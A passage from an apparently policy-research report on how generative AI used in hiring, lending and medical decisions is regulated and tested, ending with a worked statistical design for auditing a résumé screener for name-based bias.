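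A system on the market before the new date is exempt from the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. This exemption is harder to apply to generative models than to most products. If a supplier replaces the language model inside a résumé screener in 2028, the screener may treat applicants quite differently while looking the same to its users. The regulation does not specifically address whether such a replacement counts as a significant change.

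The amendments also allow wider use of sensitive data in bias testing. Testers often need data on race, health or sexual orientation, which EU privacy law restricts. Providers and deployers may now use such data to detect and correct bias if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The regulation states that deployers have no obligation to run these checks. It also bars other parties from accessing the data, which could make it hard for a deployer to hire an outside auditor.

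### Lending and bank supervision

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending but does not tell lenders how to test for it. Whether the act covers disparate impact is disputed. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the act, moved to remove disparate impact from those rules.

The act does require a lender to give a rejected applicant the specific main reasons, or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. In effect, the reasons must be accurate, and the explanations that generative models produce may not be. The loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues suggests that a lender that copied a model's explanation into its letter could give a false reason without realising it.

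Bank supervisors are also concerned that a faulty model could cause losses for the bank. From 2011, their guidance called for banks to validate models and monitor the results. Three federal agencies replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, which supervises national banks. The new guidance covers testing, validation, monitoring and products from outside suppliers, but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

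Federal guidance therefore covers how a bank should validate a conventional credit score, but not a language model that reads loan files. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties on risk management and governance still apply to generative models despite the exclusion. But those duties include little detail on how to test a model. The OCC said that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI, which suggests that more specific guidance was still at an early stage.

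### Medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some medical software as a device, but the law excludes much other medical software. The exclusions include software for hospital administration, software that serves as patient records, and some decision support software for professionals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

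FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains when decision support is excluded. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
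- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently, so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The last condition rules out urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it expects to increase under time pressure.

To stay outside the FDA's device rules, software normally has to offer options instead of a single answer. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce those rules on software that offers just that option and meets the other conditions. The FDA's examples show how small changes can bring a product back under its oversight.

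| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversees as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends a type of care for chronic back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |

These boundaries depend on the input, the user and the urgency, not on how often the software is wrong. A tool that advises emergency nurses on triage would probably be a device, while a model that summarises charts for a doctor may not be, even though its omissions can also cause harm. For excluded software, the FDA recommends that developers describe the data, the results of clinical studies and any groups for which performance is untested or varies widely. This information would help buyers, but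 the recommendation is not binding and the FDA does not review the software before sale.

Devices face stricter rules. Most AI devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows, partly through performance tests, that they are "substantially equivalent" to an existing device. Manufacturers can also submit a plan describing future software changes and how they will assess them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Such plans could suit generative models, since their suppliers update them often, but they cover only changes that the manufacturer planned.

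As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. The publication also reports that the agency doesn't currently oversee commercial chatbots. FDA guidance classes software that gives medical recommendations to patients as a device, but the legal definition depends on the intended use, which probably explains why these chatbots aren't covered. A company that presents its chatbot as a source of general information can argue that it did not intend the chatbot to diagnose anyone, even if patients use it that way.

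The FDA is still considering how to test generative devices. In August 2026, it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it says is neither draft nor final guidance. One idea is to assess models partly as medicine assesses doctors, with exams, supervision and public reporting. Another is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, under the paper's approach, oversight would increase with how independently a product acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Products for patients might face stricter controls, because patients are less able to recognise mistakes.

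### Who tests a model the deployer cannot inspect?

Most employers, banks and hospitals buy access to models whose training data and internal workings they can't see. This usually does not excuse them from legal responsibility. Under Title VII, an employer is responsible for its own selection decisions, no matter who built the screening tool. In New York City, the employer must make sure that an audit has been done, even if the supplier arranged it.

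A deployer can measure selection rates and run paired-profile tests without seeing inside the model. Larger obstacles can be a contract that doesn't allow testing, a supplier that doesn't give notice of changes, or too few cases.

EU law divides testing duties more explicitly. The provider of a hiring system must test it and give deployers the information they need. But if an employer screens applicants with a general chatbot that wasn't sold for hiring, it may have changed the chatbot's purpose and so become the provider, with all of a provider's duties, including testing. The chatbot's developer must then give the employer some information, but less than the seller of a finished hiring system would have to prepare. Many small employers may not realise that a few prompts could have this effect.

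A medical device maker has to show that its finished product is safe, even if it built the product on another company's model. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information directly with the agency, which could then examine details that the device maker never sees. Hospitals would still need to check how the device performs on their own patients. MedTech Dive reports that it remains unsettled who should monitor performance over time.

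### Should the law specify the tests?

A law that names a test makes it possible to compare systems and see who has complied. Under a general duty to take care, a company can run several reasonable tests and report the one with the best result, as Zollo and colleagues warned. The company may also keep the results private, as Workday did. An applicant who suspects bias has little to cite if the law doesn't specify what the company should have measured.

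A test written into law can be wrong for many of the systems it covers. An impact ratio is a sensible measure for a screener that rejects applicants, but not for a model that writes summaries or gives urgent medical advice. The OCC similarly notes that a practice that suits one bank may not suit another with different risks. The main fairness measures also conflict, so a law that required one would often force companies to do worse on another. Models also change faster than statutes, so a required test can become outdated.

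Cost is the other main objection. Critics of Colorado's first law expected it to impose heavy costs and drive technology companies away, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Because the law never took effect, their prediction is weak evidence of what its duties would have cost. In the EU, though, companies found flexible duties burdensome partly because the standards explaining how to comply were not ready. A vague duty can cost more than a specific one if every company has to hire lawyers to interpret it.

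New York City's law specifies how to calculate its metric but leaves employers to judge whether the law covers them, and few publish results. A clear scope and active enforcement probably matter at least as much as the choice of metric.

Lawmakers could also regulate the testing procedure without prescribing a metric. A law could require the deployer or supplier to choose a metric and a threshold before testing, explain why they suit the decision, report every test, and repeat the main one when the model changes. The EU's requirement to set metrics and thresholds in advance covers part of this. Under such a law, a company could still choose an easy threshold, but regulators, buyers and applicants could see the choice and challenge it.

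## Why is current evaluation judged too weak for regulated use?

Current evaluation is judged too weak mainly because published tests seldom show how a specific system performs in a specific use, with a known margin of error. A bank, hospital or employer needs that evidence to rely on a generative model. For example, an employer might need to know that its résumé screener, with its current prompt and model version, misses about 10% of qualified applicants, and how far off that estimate could be. A poorly tested system may still be safe and fair.

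Both researchers and developers have criticised current evaluation. Zollo and colleagues argue that fairness tests mostly use simplified settings, which leave out long conversations and changes that users make to the model. Gehrmann and colleagues, most of whom work for Bloomberg, argue that safety research concentrates on isolated models and general subjects such as toxicity, and neglects the rules of specialised industries. US bank regulators left generative models out of their guidance, but they cited the novelty of the technology rather than weak tests.

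### What benchmarks measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks, or how well each one measures what its creators say it measures. The benchmarks came from leading computer science conferences between 2018 and 2024. For each one, 29 experts recorded how its creators defined the subject, chose the tasks and scored the answers.

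About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

More than a quarter of the benchmarks included questions chosen partly because they were easy to obtain. This can bias results in ways that are hard to notice. For instance, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

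The review is limited because it covered conference papers, not developers' internal tests or specialised medical journals, and most of the benchmarks had nothing to do with high-stakes decisions. When two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately. A test may also be sound even if its paper gives no evidence of validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the 16% figure does not mean that every reported difference between models is noise. It also describes a review in which a European Commission research centre found nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks, including misaligned incentives and gaming.

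A common check on construct validity is to compare several tests of the same quality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that their scores should correlate with each other, and less strongly with scores on tests of other qualities. Fairness benchmarks can fail even an easier version of this check, because models' rankings can change when only the question format changes.

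Many safety benchmarks also ignore the severity of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates and only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. The review also found that 81% covered only risks that the designers had defined in advance.

A pass rate also doesn't show how often a dangerous situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of unsafe requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that are of that type. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused 97.8% of benchmark requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, these subjects made up 0.05% and 5.93% of queries:

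Self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00001

Sexual content: 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.009

The failure rates on the benchmark differ by a factor of seven, but the expected frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. (The paper's printed value for sexual content, 0.0012, does not follow from its formula.) Risk also depends on how much harm each failure does, and one bad answer about self-harm may do far more damage than many about sexual content.

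### Exam questions and real patients

Medicine has the best figures on how realistic the tests are, and the usual starting point is a 2025 review by Bedi and colleagues. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) reports that nearly half of the review's more than 500 studies used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* reports that only 15.8% of the studies examined fairness and 1.2% examined calibration.

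*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covered far more studies, 4,609 in total, published between January 2022 and September 2025.

| Type of study | Number | Share of all studies |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |
| Randomised trials (included in the row above) | 19 | 0.4% |

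The rise from 5% to 23% may reflect some progress, but the two reviews selected studies differently, and Chen and colleagues used language models to help sort theirs. A review of eye care, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, found real patient data in a similar share, 24% of 187 studies. Another 26% gave too little detail to show where their data came from. In mental health, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* describes "important, although still incomplete, progress", as studies with real clinical data begin to appear.

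Medical licensing exams are a weak test of the best models, which now get nearly perfect scores on them. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) argues that these exams do not reflect the complexity of clinical practice, and instead tests models on tasks such as writing notes and planning treatment. These tests are a clear improvement, but they still leave out the doctor or patient who acts on the answer.

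### Results without a margin of error

At least a quarter of the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed had samples smaller than 30. If a model gets 27 of 30 cases right, its measured accuracy is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. A hospital that needed at least 85% accuracy could not tell from this result whether the model was good enough.

Chance variation between runs adds more uncertainty. In the Norwegian safety test by Gautam and colleagues, a model's score from a single run typically differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Averaging nine runs reduced the difference to 0.9 points, partly because those nine were among the ten. A buyer who ran the test once could easily prefer the worse of two models with true scores five points apart.

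This is one of the easier weaknesses to fix because repeated runs require few resources, but they do not make up for a small set of cases.

### What outsiders can examine

Outside testers usually have *black-box access*, meaning they can send prompts and read the answers but cannot inspect the model. Developers decide who gets deeper access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Some government institutes and non-profit evaluators have had it, but it remains rare. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that black-box access is not enough for many rigorous audits, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats.

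*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators who do gain access typically have limited technical information and time. It also acknowledges developers' concerns that evaluators could leak trade secrets and that supporting them takes up staff time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that if the terms are too strict, evaluators may be unable to follow up an unexpected finding. Secure facilities could reduce the conflict between scrutiny and secrecy, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers have put in place less than is possible.

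In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

Much of this debate concerns dangerous capabilities of the most advanced models, and the commitments would do little to help a rejected job applicant. An outsider auditing an employer's résumé screener needs the employer's prompt, cut-off score and records of who applied. The employer or its software supplier holds these, so an evaluator working inside OpenAI would not see them.

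### Model updates and monitoring after release

A test result applies only to the version of the system tested. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend repeating a safety comparison whenever a model is updated. The repeat must use the same scenarios, grading guide, judge and settings, because changing any of these means the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. Even then, they say, the scores do not certify that a system is safe to deploy.

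Model updates are a bigger problem for large trials than for other evaluations. The tool in the Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, but a hospital that buys a similar tool today will probably get a newer model.

Monitoring could show whether an updated system still works, but the methods are immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops with government, industry and academic experts and a review of 87 papers. Participants said trusted standards for monitoring were lacking, and one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Participants also had trouble checking suppliers' new features before staff began using them.

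Developers and deployers each lack information that the other has. Suppose a lender's rejection rate rises because its supplier has changed the model. The lender sees the rise but may not know about the change, and the supplier may not know that anyone uses the model on loan files. Privacy law may prevent the lender from sharing the files that would reveal the cause.

The report by Rao and colleagues is good evidence that practitioners find monitoring difficult. It is weak evidence of how rare monitoring is, because they did not count how many organisations monitor their systems and the workshops took place in spring 2025.

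### Testing by interested parties

Buyers often rely on the results that developers publish when they release a model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 of these release reports with 248 later sources, mostly from outside evaluators. It scored the detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias and privacy, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a well-explained one. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

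The gap in scores between outside evaluations and developers' own reports is probably exaggerated. The researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for tests of each subject, so nearly all of them had something to report, while developers scored zero on any subject they left out. The scores also measure how detailed a report is, not how good the test was.

Developers' reporting on bias became less detailed over time, though not steadily. The average score fell from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, citing the political climate, said bias is "something we downplay". The same person said evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation.

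Independent tests can contradict a supplier's marketing. Doctors use specialised AI tools such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which their suppliers promote as optimised for medicine. Dennstädt says in *Medicine*, an article on the German technology site Heise, that general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did better than both tools in a recent comparison.

### Drugs and credit models as a standard

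In *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, University College London health misinformation researcher Ruani compares chatbots with regulated medicines and devices. Ruani points out that companies released chatbots without mandatory safety trials or agreed tests for preventing harm.

Banking offers a closer comparison, because banks have long had to check statistical models that affect their business. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes what a sound check includes. The bank examines the model's design, assumptions and data, compares its predictions with actual outcomes, and keeps monitoring it in use. It also has the work challenged by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes. The same principles apply to a supplier's model, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

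The table compares these standards with common practice for generative models.

| | New drug | Bank's credit model | Generative model in a high-stakes decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evidence covers | One product, dose and condition | One model and its stated purpose | Often a general model, not the deployer's system |
| Main evidence | Controlled trials in patients | Predictions compared with actual repayment | Mostly exams and invented cases, at least in medicine |
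| Uncertainty | Planned sample size, reported intervals | Known limitations and acceptable ranges of performance | Often missing |
| Who checks | Company runs trials, regulator reviews them | Independent experts, who may work for the bank | Often the developer, or outsiders with limited access |
| After release | Company must report serious side effects | Bank monitors performance | No widely accepted standard |

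The bank standard is less strict in practice than the table suggests. The guidance is not binding and mainly addresses losses to the bank rather than unfairness to applicants. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that regulators also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported that regulators were still planning a request for information on generative AI.

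Testing by an interested party can be credible under the right rules. Regulators accept drug companies' own trials because the companies have to set out the main outcome in advance and let the regulator examine the data. The comparison with drugs has limits, though. Unlike a drug, a résumé screener changes with each employer's prompt, so other employers would learn less from one good trial. On the other hand, a tester can run thousands of résumés through a screener in a day without putting anyone at risk.

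### Are human decisions any better?

The strongest reply to the critics is that human decisions are also biased and few organisations audit them. Recruiters discriminate in field experiments, and emergency staff misjudge many serious cases. If an employer must prove that its AI screener is fair but never has to check its recruiters, the rules favour the recruiters even when they are worse. OpenAI makes this kind of comparison between AI and people when it measures its models against physicians.

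Human performance is the right comparison for deciding whether to adopt a system, and it may justify accepting an imperfect one. But the employer still has to measure both the recruiters and the screener. Published comparisons do not establish whether people or models perform better in general. In the review by Chen and colleagues, models outperformed people in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, and the results depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had.

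Many employers can also share one screener, so a screener that is only slightly better than the average recruiter could still leave some applicants worse off.

### Recent results and completed trials

Recent models show small or no gaps between groups in many hiring tests, including those by Vohra and Ravikiran and by Gao and colleagues. These results are good evidence against the claim that current language models generally reject Black applicants or women more often. They are weaker evidence that an employer's own prompt will produce similarly small gaps, because Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps after adding realistic details about the company.

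Randomised trials answer the criticism more directly, because they test a particular system with real users. Some have found that doctors make better decisions with a model's help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, combined the research on clinicians working with models and judged the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. They recommend larger trials in several hospitals, with the main outcomes set in advance. The existing trials support the systems they tested, and similar systems with similar users, but not medical AI in general.

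### The cost of waiting

Delaying a tool to gather better evidence can also harm people. Suppose a clinic network handles 400,000 consultations a year, and the tool would prevent one serious error per 1,000 consultations. Waiting a year would then result in 400 avoidable errors. If the tool instead caused serious errors at that rate, the same delay would prevent 400.

This is a good argument against demanding complete proof before any use, particularly where the alternative is poor care or none, but a system's effects still need to be measured because only measurement can show which of the two cases applies. For conventional models, the Federal Reserve's guidance lets a bank use a model in urgent cases before validation is complete, if the bank tells the people involved about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The FDA has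 discussed a similar arrangement for generative medical devices. Both approaches depend on monitoring, which is one of the weakest parts of current practice.

### Does existing liability make up for weak tests?

Organisations are already responsible for many of the decisions they make with AI. Zollo and colleagues note that US discrimination law applies when a language model selects applicants. Sullivan & Cromwell makes a similar point about banks' general risk-management duties. Gehrmann and colleagues explain that financial rules often apply regardless of the technology. For example, a US broker's messages to clients must be fair and balanced, whether a person or a model drafts them.

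Liability gives these organisations a reason to test, but it does not produce the evidence. It usually takes effect after someone has been harmed, and a rejected applicant rarely has the records needed to prove discrimination. Zollo and colleagues add that current rules do not make clear how liability works when users modify a model.

Critics disagree about whether better testing methods or regulation should come first. Zollo and colleagues argue that better methods must precede policy, because vague rules let companies comply by running tests that reveal little. Ruani wants enforceable standards for health chatbots, and interviews by Reuel and colleagues suggest that some developers will not test for bias until regulation requires it. The better order probably depends on the use. Lawmakers have little reason to wait for better tests for a screener that accepts or rejects applicants, but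 methods for testing summaries and long conversations are much less developed.

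## How would an adequate test of one system be built?

Suppose an employer wants a language model to screen résumés for 60 kinds of office job, which together attract 20,000 applications a year. The model outputs "shortlist" or "reject" for each applicant. It shortlists about 30% of them, and recruiters read only those applicants' résumés. All figures given for this employer are illustrative.

The employer has to assemble its test from several sources. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026, describes consistent practices for such testing as "only beginning to emerge".

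### The claim and the system

The first step is to write down what the test should show. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define precisely what they will and won't measure before they choose a test. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. It notes that one employer may care most about not missing strong candidates, while another may want to filter out weak ones. Here nobody reads the rejected files, so missed candidates matter more. The employer writes down two claims: the screener shortlists at least 90% of qualified applicants, and swapping a white-sounding name for a Black-sounding one changes the shortlisting rate by less than one percentage point.

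The next step is to keep the system constant during the test. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026), which sets out an audit procedure for insurance prices, recommends sending all requests within a short period, in case the model changes, and storing the model version with every answer. The employer should also record its prompt, its settings and the software that converts résumés to text. If the supplier offers no fixed version, the result applies only to the model that was running on the test dates.

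### The largest tolerable gap

Huang and Hooker require auditors to make every design choice before they examine the data. One of these choices is the *margin*, the largest gap they will tolerate. Under the four-fifths rule, this employer could shortlist 30% of one group and 24% of another, a gap of six percentage points. The employer sets a stricter margin of one point because a name should have no effect.

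A margin of a few percentage points can be generous when errors are rare. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, tested their own company's software, which recommends whether US health insurers should approve a treatment. They allowed error rates to differ between groups by five percentage points, but the software was wrong in only about 6% of cases. One group could therefore have had nearly twice the error rate of another and stayed within the margin. They also counted wrongful approvals and unnecessary referrals to a human reviewer as the same kind of error, so equal totals could hide longer delays for one group. The employer should count wrongful rejections separately from other errors.

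### Cases from the employer's own jobs

Castleman and colleagues' method for creating résumés with a known order also works with an employer's internal job descriptions. To test the first claim, the employer needs résumés that meet every requirement. If the screener shortlists 90% of 385 such résumés, the 95% confidence interval is about 87% to 93%. Testing weaker versions of the same résumés shows whether the screener shortlists everyone.

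People who know the jobs should check a sample of the cases. Castleman and colleagues read 80 pairs and removed four with minor errors, such as a skill that had changed only in the opening summary. They also dropped pairs whose texts differed by fewer than 120 characters. The employer should keep its cases private, as the International Network suggests, so they don't end up in a later model's training data.

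### How many pairs?

The number of pairs for the name test depends on how often the two copies of a résumé get different decisions. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Gao and colleagues found that 5.8% of pairs were discordant. If the employer's pilot gives the same figure, it can use a standard formula for paired data. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a nutrition study in Nairobi, used this formula to plan a comparison of two questionnaires. With p for the discordant share and d for the gap to detect:

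n = [1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − d²)]² / d²

n = [1.96 × √0.058 + 0.84 × √(0.058 − 0.0001)]² / 0.0001 ≈ 4,545 pairs

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% *power*, an 80% chance that a real gap of one point would give a significant result. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many pairs. The number of pairs also depends on the discordant share, which ranged from 2.3% to 15.2% across the models that Gao and colleagues tested. Shares in that range would require about 1,800 to 11,900 pairs. G*Power, a free program described in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, does the calculation.

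The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a job posting may give similar results. With m pairs per posting, the employer has to multiply the sample by the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ measures how alike the results within a posting are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different postings) to 1 (identical). In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing with 13 repeats per task, the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. In the GPT-3.5-turbo race test, it was close to 1. The standard error is about 0.155 points if all pairs are treated as independent, and about 0.156 when derived from the published interval, which allows for shared postings.

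Gao and colleagues had 6,006 postings, but this employer has only 60. If ρ is 0.005, the employer needs about 7,300 pairs. If ρ is 0.02, no number of pairs is enough, because 60 postings cannot provide more information than 60 / 0.02 = 3,000 independent pairs. The employer can add old job advertisements or limit its claim to these 60 jobs as currently advertised. Under the narrower claim, differences between jobs no longer add sampling error, but it does not cover new jobs.

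Running each pair several times is a poor substitute for adding cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) distinguishes uncertainty due to the choice of questions from uncertainty in a model's answers to them, and repeated runs reduce only the uncertainty in the answers.

### From "no gap found" to "no gap larger than one point"

The calculation above is for detecting a gap. To support its claim, the employer needs an equivalence test, in which the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie between −1 and +1 points. If the true gap is zero, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing is:

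n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.058 / 0.01² ≈ 4,960 pairs

Huang and Hooker's formula uses 0.84 in place of 1.28, which gives about 3,580 pairs. That many pairs provide an 80% chance of clearing each end of the range separately, so a perfectly fair screener would clear both only about 60% of the time. A true gap of just half a point would raise the number of pairs the employer needs to about 14,300.

Huang and Hooker use three verdicts: pass if the interval lies inside the margin, fail if it lies entirely outside, and insufficient information otherwise. The table shows four possible results, assuming independent pairs. A positive gap favours white names.

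| Pairs | Only white name shortlisted | Only Black name shortlisted | Gap and 90% interval (points) | Differs significantly from zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 150 | 140 | 0.2 (−0.4 to 0.8) | No | Pass |
| 5,000 | 160 | 130 | 0.6 (0.0 to 1.2) | No | Insufficient information |
| 5,000 | 200 | 90 | 2.2 (1.6 to 2.8) | Yes | Fail |
| 20,000 | 620 | 540 | 0.4 (0.1 to 0.7) | Yes | Pass |

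An employer that relied on an ordinary significance test would report "no significant bias" for the second row, although the gap could be larger than the employer's margin. It would report bias for the last row, where the gap is real but within the margin.

Selvaraj and colleagues faced a similar problem with race, which they could identify in only 920 of 7,166 cases. The unadjusted comparison fell just inside their five-point margin, but the test had only 51% power, and the interval crossed the margin after they adjusted for another patient characteristic and for differences between the insurers' guidelines. They rightly called the result inconclusive.

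### Checking the test itself

Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that a defensible audit needs several formats, a planted disparity, and a check that each group received equally strong applications. To plant a disparity, the employer can change 50 of 5,000 answers for Black names from "shortlist" to "reject". The estimated gap should rise by exactly one percentage point. If it does not, the analysis contains an error. For a more demanding check, a colleague can secretly lower one group's chances inside the screening software to see whether the analyst finds the gap.

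The main test should use the format the employer will use in practice. Further tests can reword the prompt, add the company description or ask for a score. The employer should choose the main test in advance and report the results of every test, but whether the screener passes depends only on the main one.

The employer also plans to compare Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's, for a total of four comparisons. If it is looking for gaps, it must correct for multiple testing. Dividing the 5% significance level by four raises the requirement from 4,545 pairs to about 6,500 per comparison. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library for comparing language models, includes corrections of this kind and accounts for related cases.

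To claim that all four gaps are below one point, the employer needs every equivalence test to pass, so it doesn't have to correct for multiple testing. However, even with a perfectly fair screener, four independent tests with 80% power would all pass only 41% of the time. Raising the chance that all four pass to 80% takes about 7,400 pairs per comparison.

### A trial run and a randomised rollout

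Invented résumés are tidier than real ones, so the employer should next run the screener on live applications without showing anyone its decisions. Roy and colleagues recommend small pilot studies for each kind of job, though they don't specify this design. Over eight weeks, recruiters might judge 3,000 applications as usual and disagree with the screener on 600. Two experienced recruiters would then review those 600 and a sample of the rest, without knowing who made which decision. The sample is needed because the recruiters and the screener may make the same mistakes.

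A hidden trial run can't show how recruiters behave once they see the screener's answers. To test this, the employer can use the screener for randomly chosen vacancies and keep the old process for the rest. It should randomise whole vacancies rather than individual applicants, because applicants for the same job compete for the same interview places, so a decision about one affects the others. The main outcome could be the share of interviewees who pass a structured interview, conducted by interviewers who don't know which process selected the candidates. The employer should also compare selection rates by group.

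The design effect applies here too. With 100 applicants per vacancy and a ρ of 0.02, the trial needs about three times as many applicants as one that randomised individuals.

### Monitoring and retesting

Rao and colleagues list six kinds of monitoring, the first of which is checking whether a system still works as intended. The employer can do this by running the same 200 private résumés every week. If four decisions normally change between runs, twelve would change by chance in fewer than one week in a thousand, so a change to the model is a more likely explanation.

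To find wrongly rejected applicants, a recruiter has to read some of the rejected files. Suppose the screener rejects 14,000 people in a year, and a recruiter reads 200 of those files at random and finds 10 qualified applicants. That would suggest the screener missed about 700 qualified applicants, with a 95% interval from about 380 to 1,250. If 5,400 of the 6,000 shortlisted applicants were qualified, the screener found about 89% of all qualified applicants, with a range of 81% to 93%. The employer would have to read more files to find out whether its 90% claim is true.

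The employer needs to monitor selection rates for each job as well as overall. However, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 24%, it needs about 860 applicants in each group, and its average job attracts 333 in total, so repeating the paired-profile test will be more informative for most jobs.

Frequent checks also cause false alarms, as all repeated testing does. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) proposes a method for auditing against a tolerance as results arrive, instead of testing a fixed dataset.

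The employer should decide in advance what will trigger a response. Roy and colleagues warn that a change to the model, prompt, answer format, screening rules or permissions can invalidate an earlier test. Huang and Hooker suggest monitoring the system against a set threshold that triggers a new audit.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Supplier changes the model, or employer changes the prompt or rules | Repeat the main tests before further use |
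| Twelve or more of the 200 weekly decisions change | Pause automatic rejections and ask the supplier what changed |
| A job's impact ratio falls below 0.8 and chance is an unlikely explanation | Have recruiters review that job's rejections |
| A repeated test fails its margin | Withdraw the screener and reconsider the people it rejected |

### When group membership is unknown

Paired-profile tests still work when applicants don't state their race, because the tester chooses the names. Monitoring real selection rates is harder. The employer can give applicants a voluntary survey and hide the answers from recruiters and the model, but missing answers can distort the results, as they may have in the pymetrics records.

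Auditors can also infer group membership from names or postcodes. Huang and Hooker advise them to document the method and its expected accuracy. In their example, they classified postcodes by whether at least half of the residents were non-white, which gives little information about any one customer.

Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates are 30% for group A and 23% for group B, an impact ratio of 0.77. Of the people labelled A, 90% belong to A, and of those labelled B, 80% belong to B. The measured rates are then:

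Labelled A: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 23% = 29.3%

Labelled B: 0.8 × 23% + 0.2 × 30% = 24.4%

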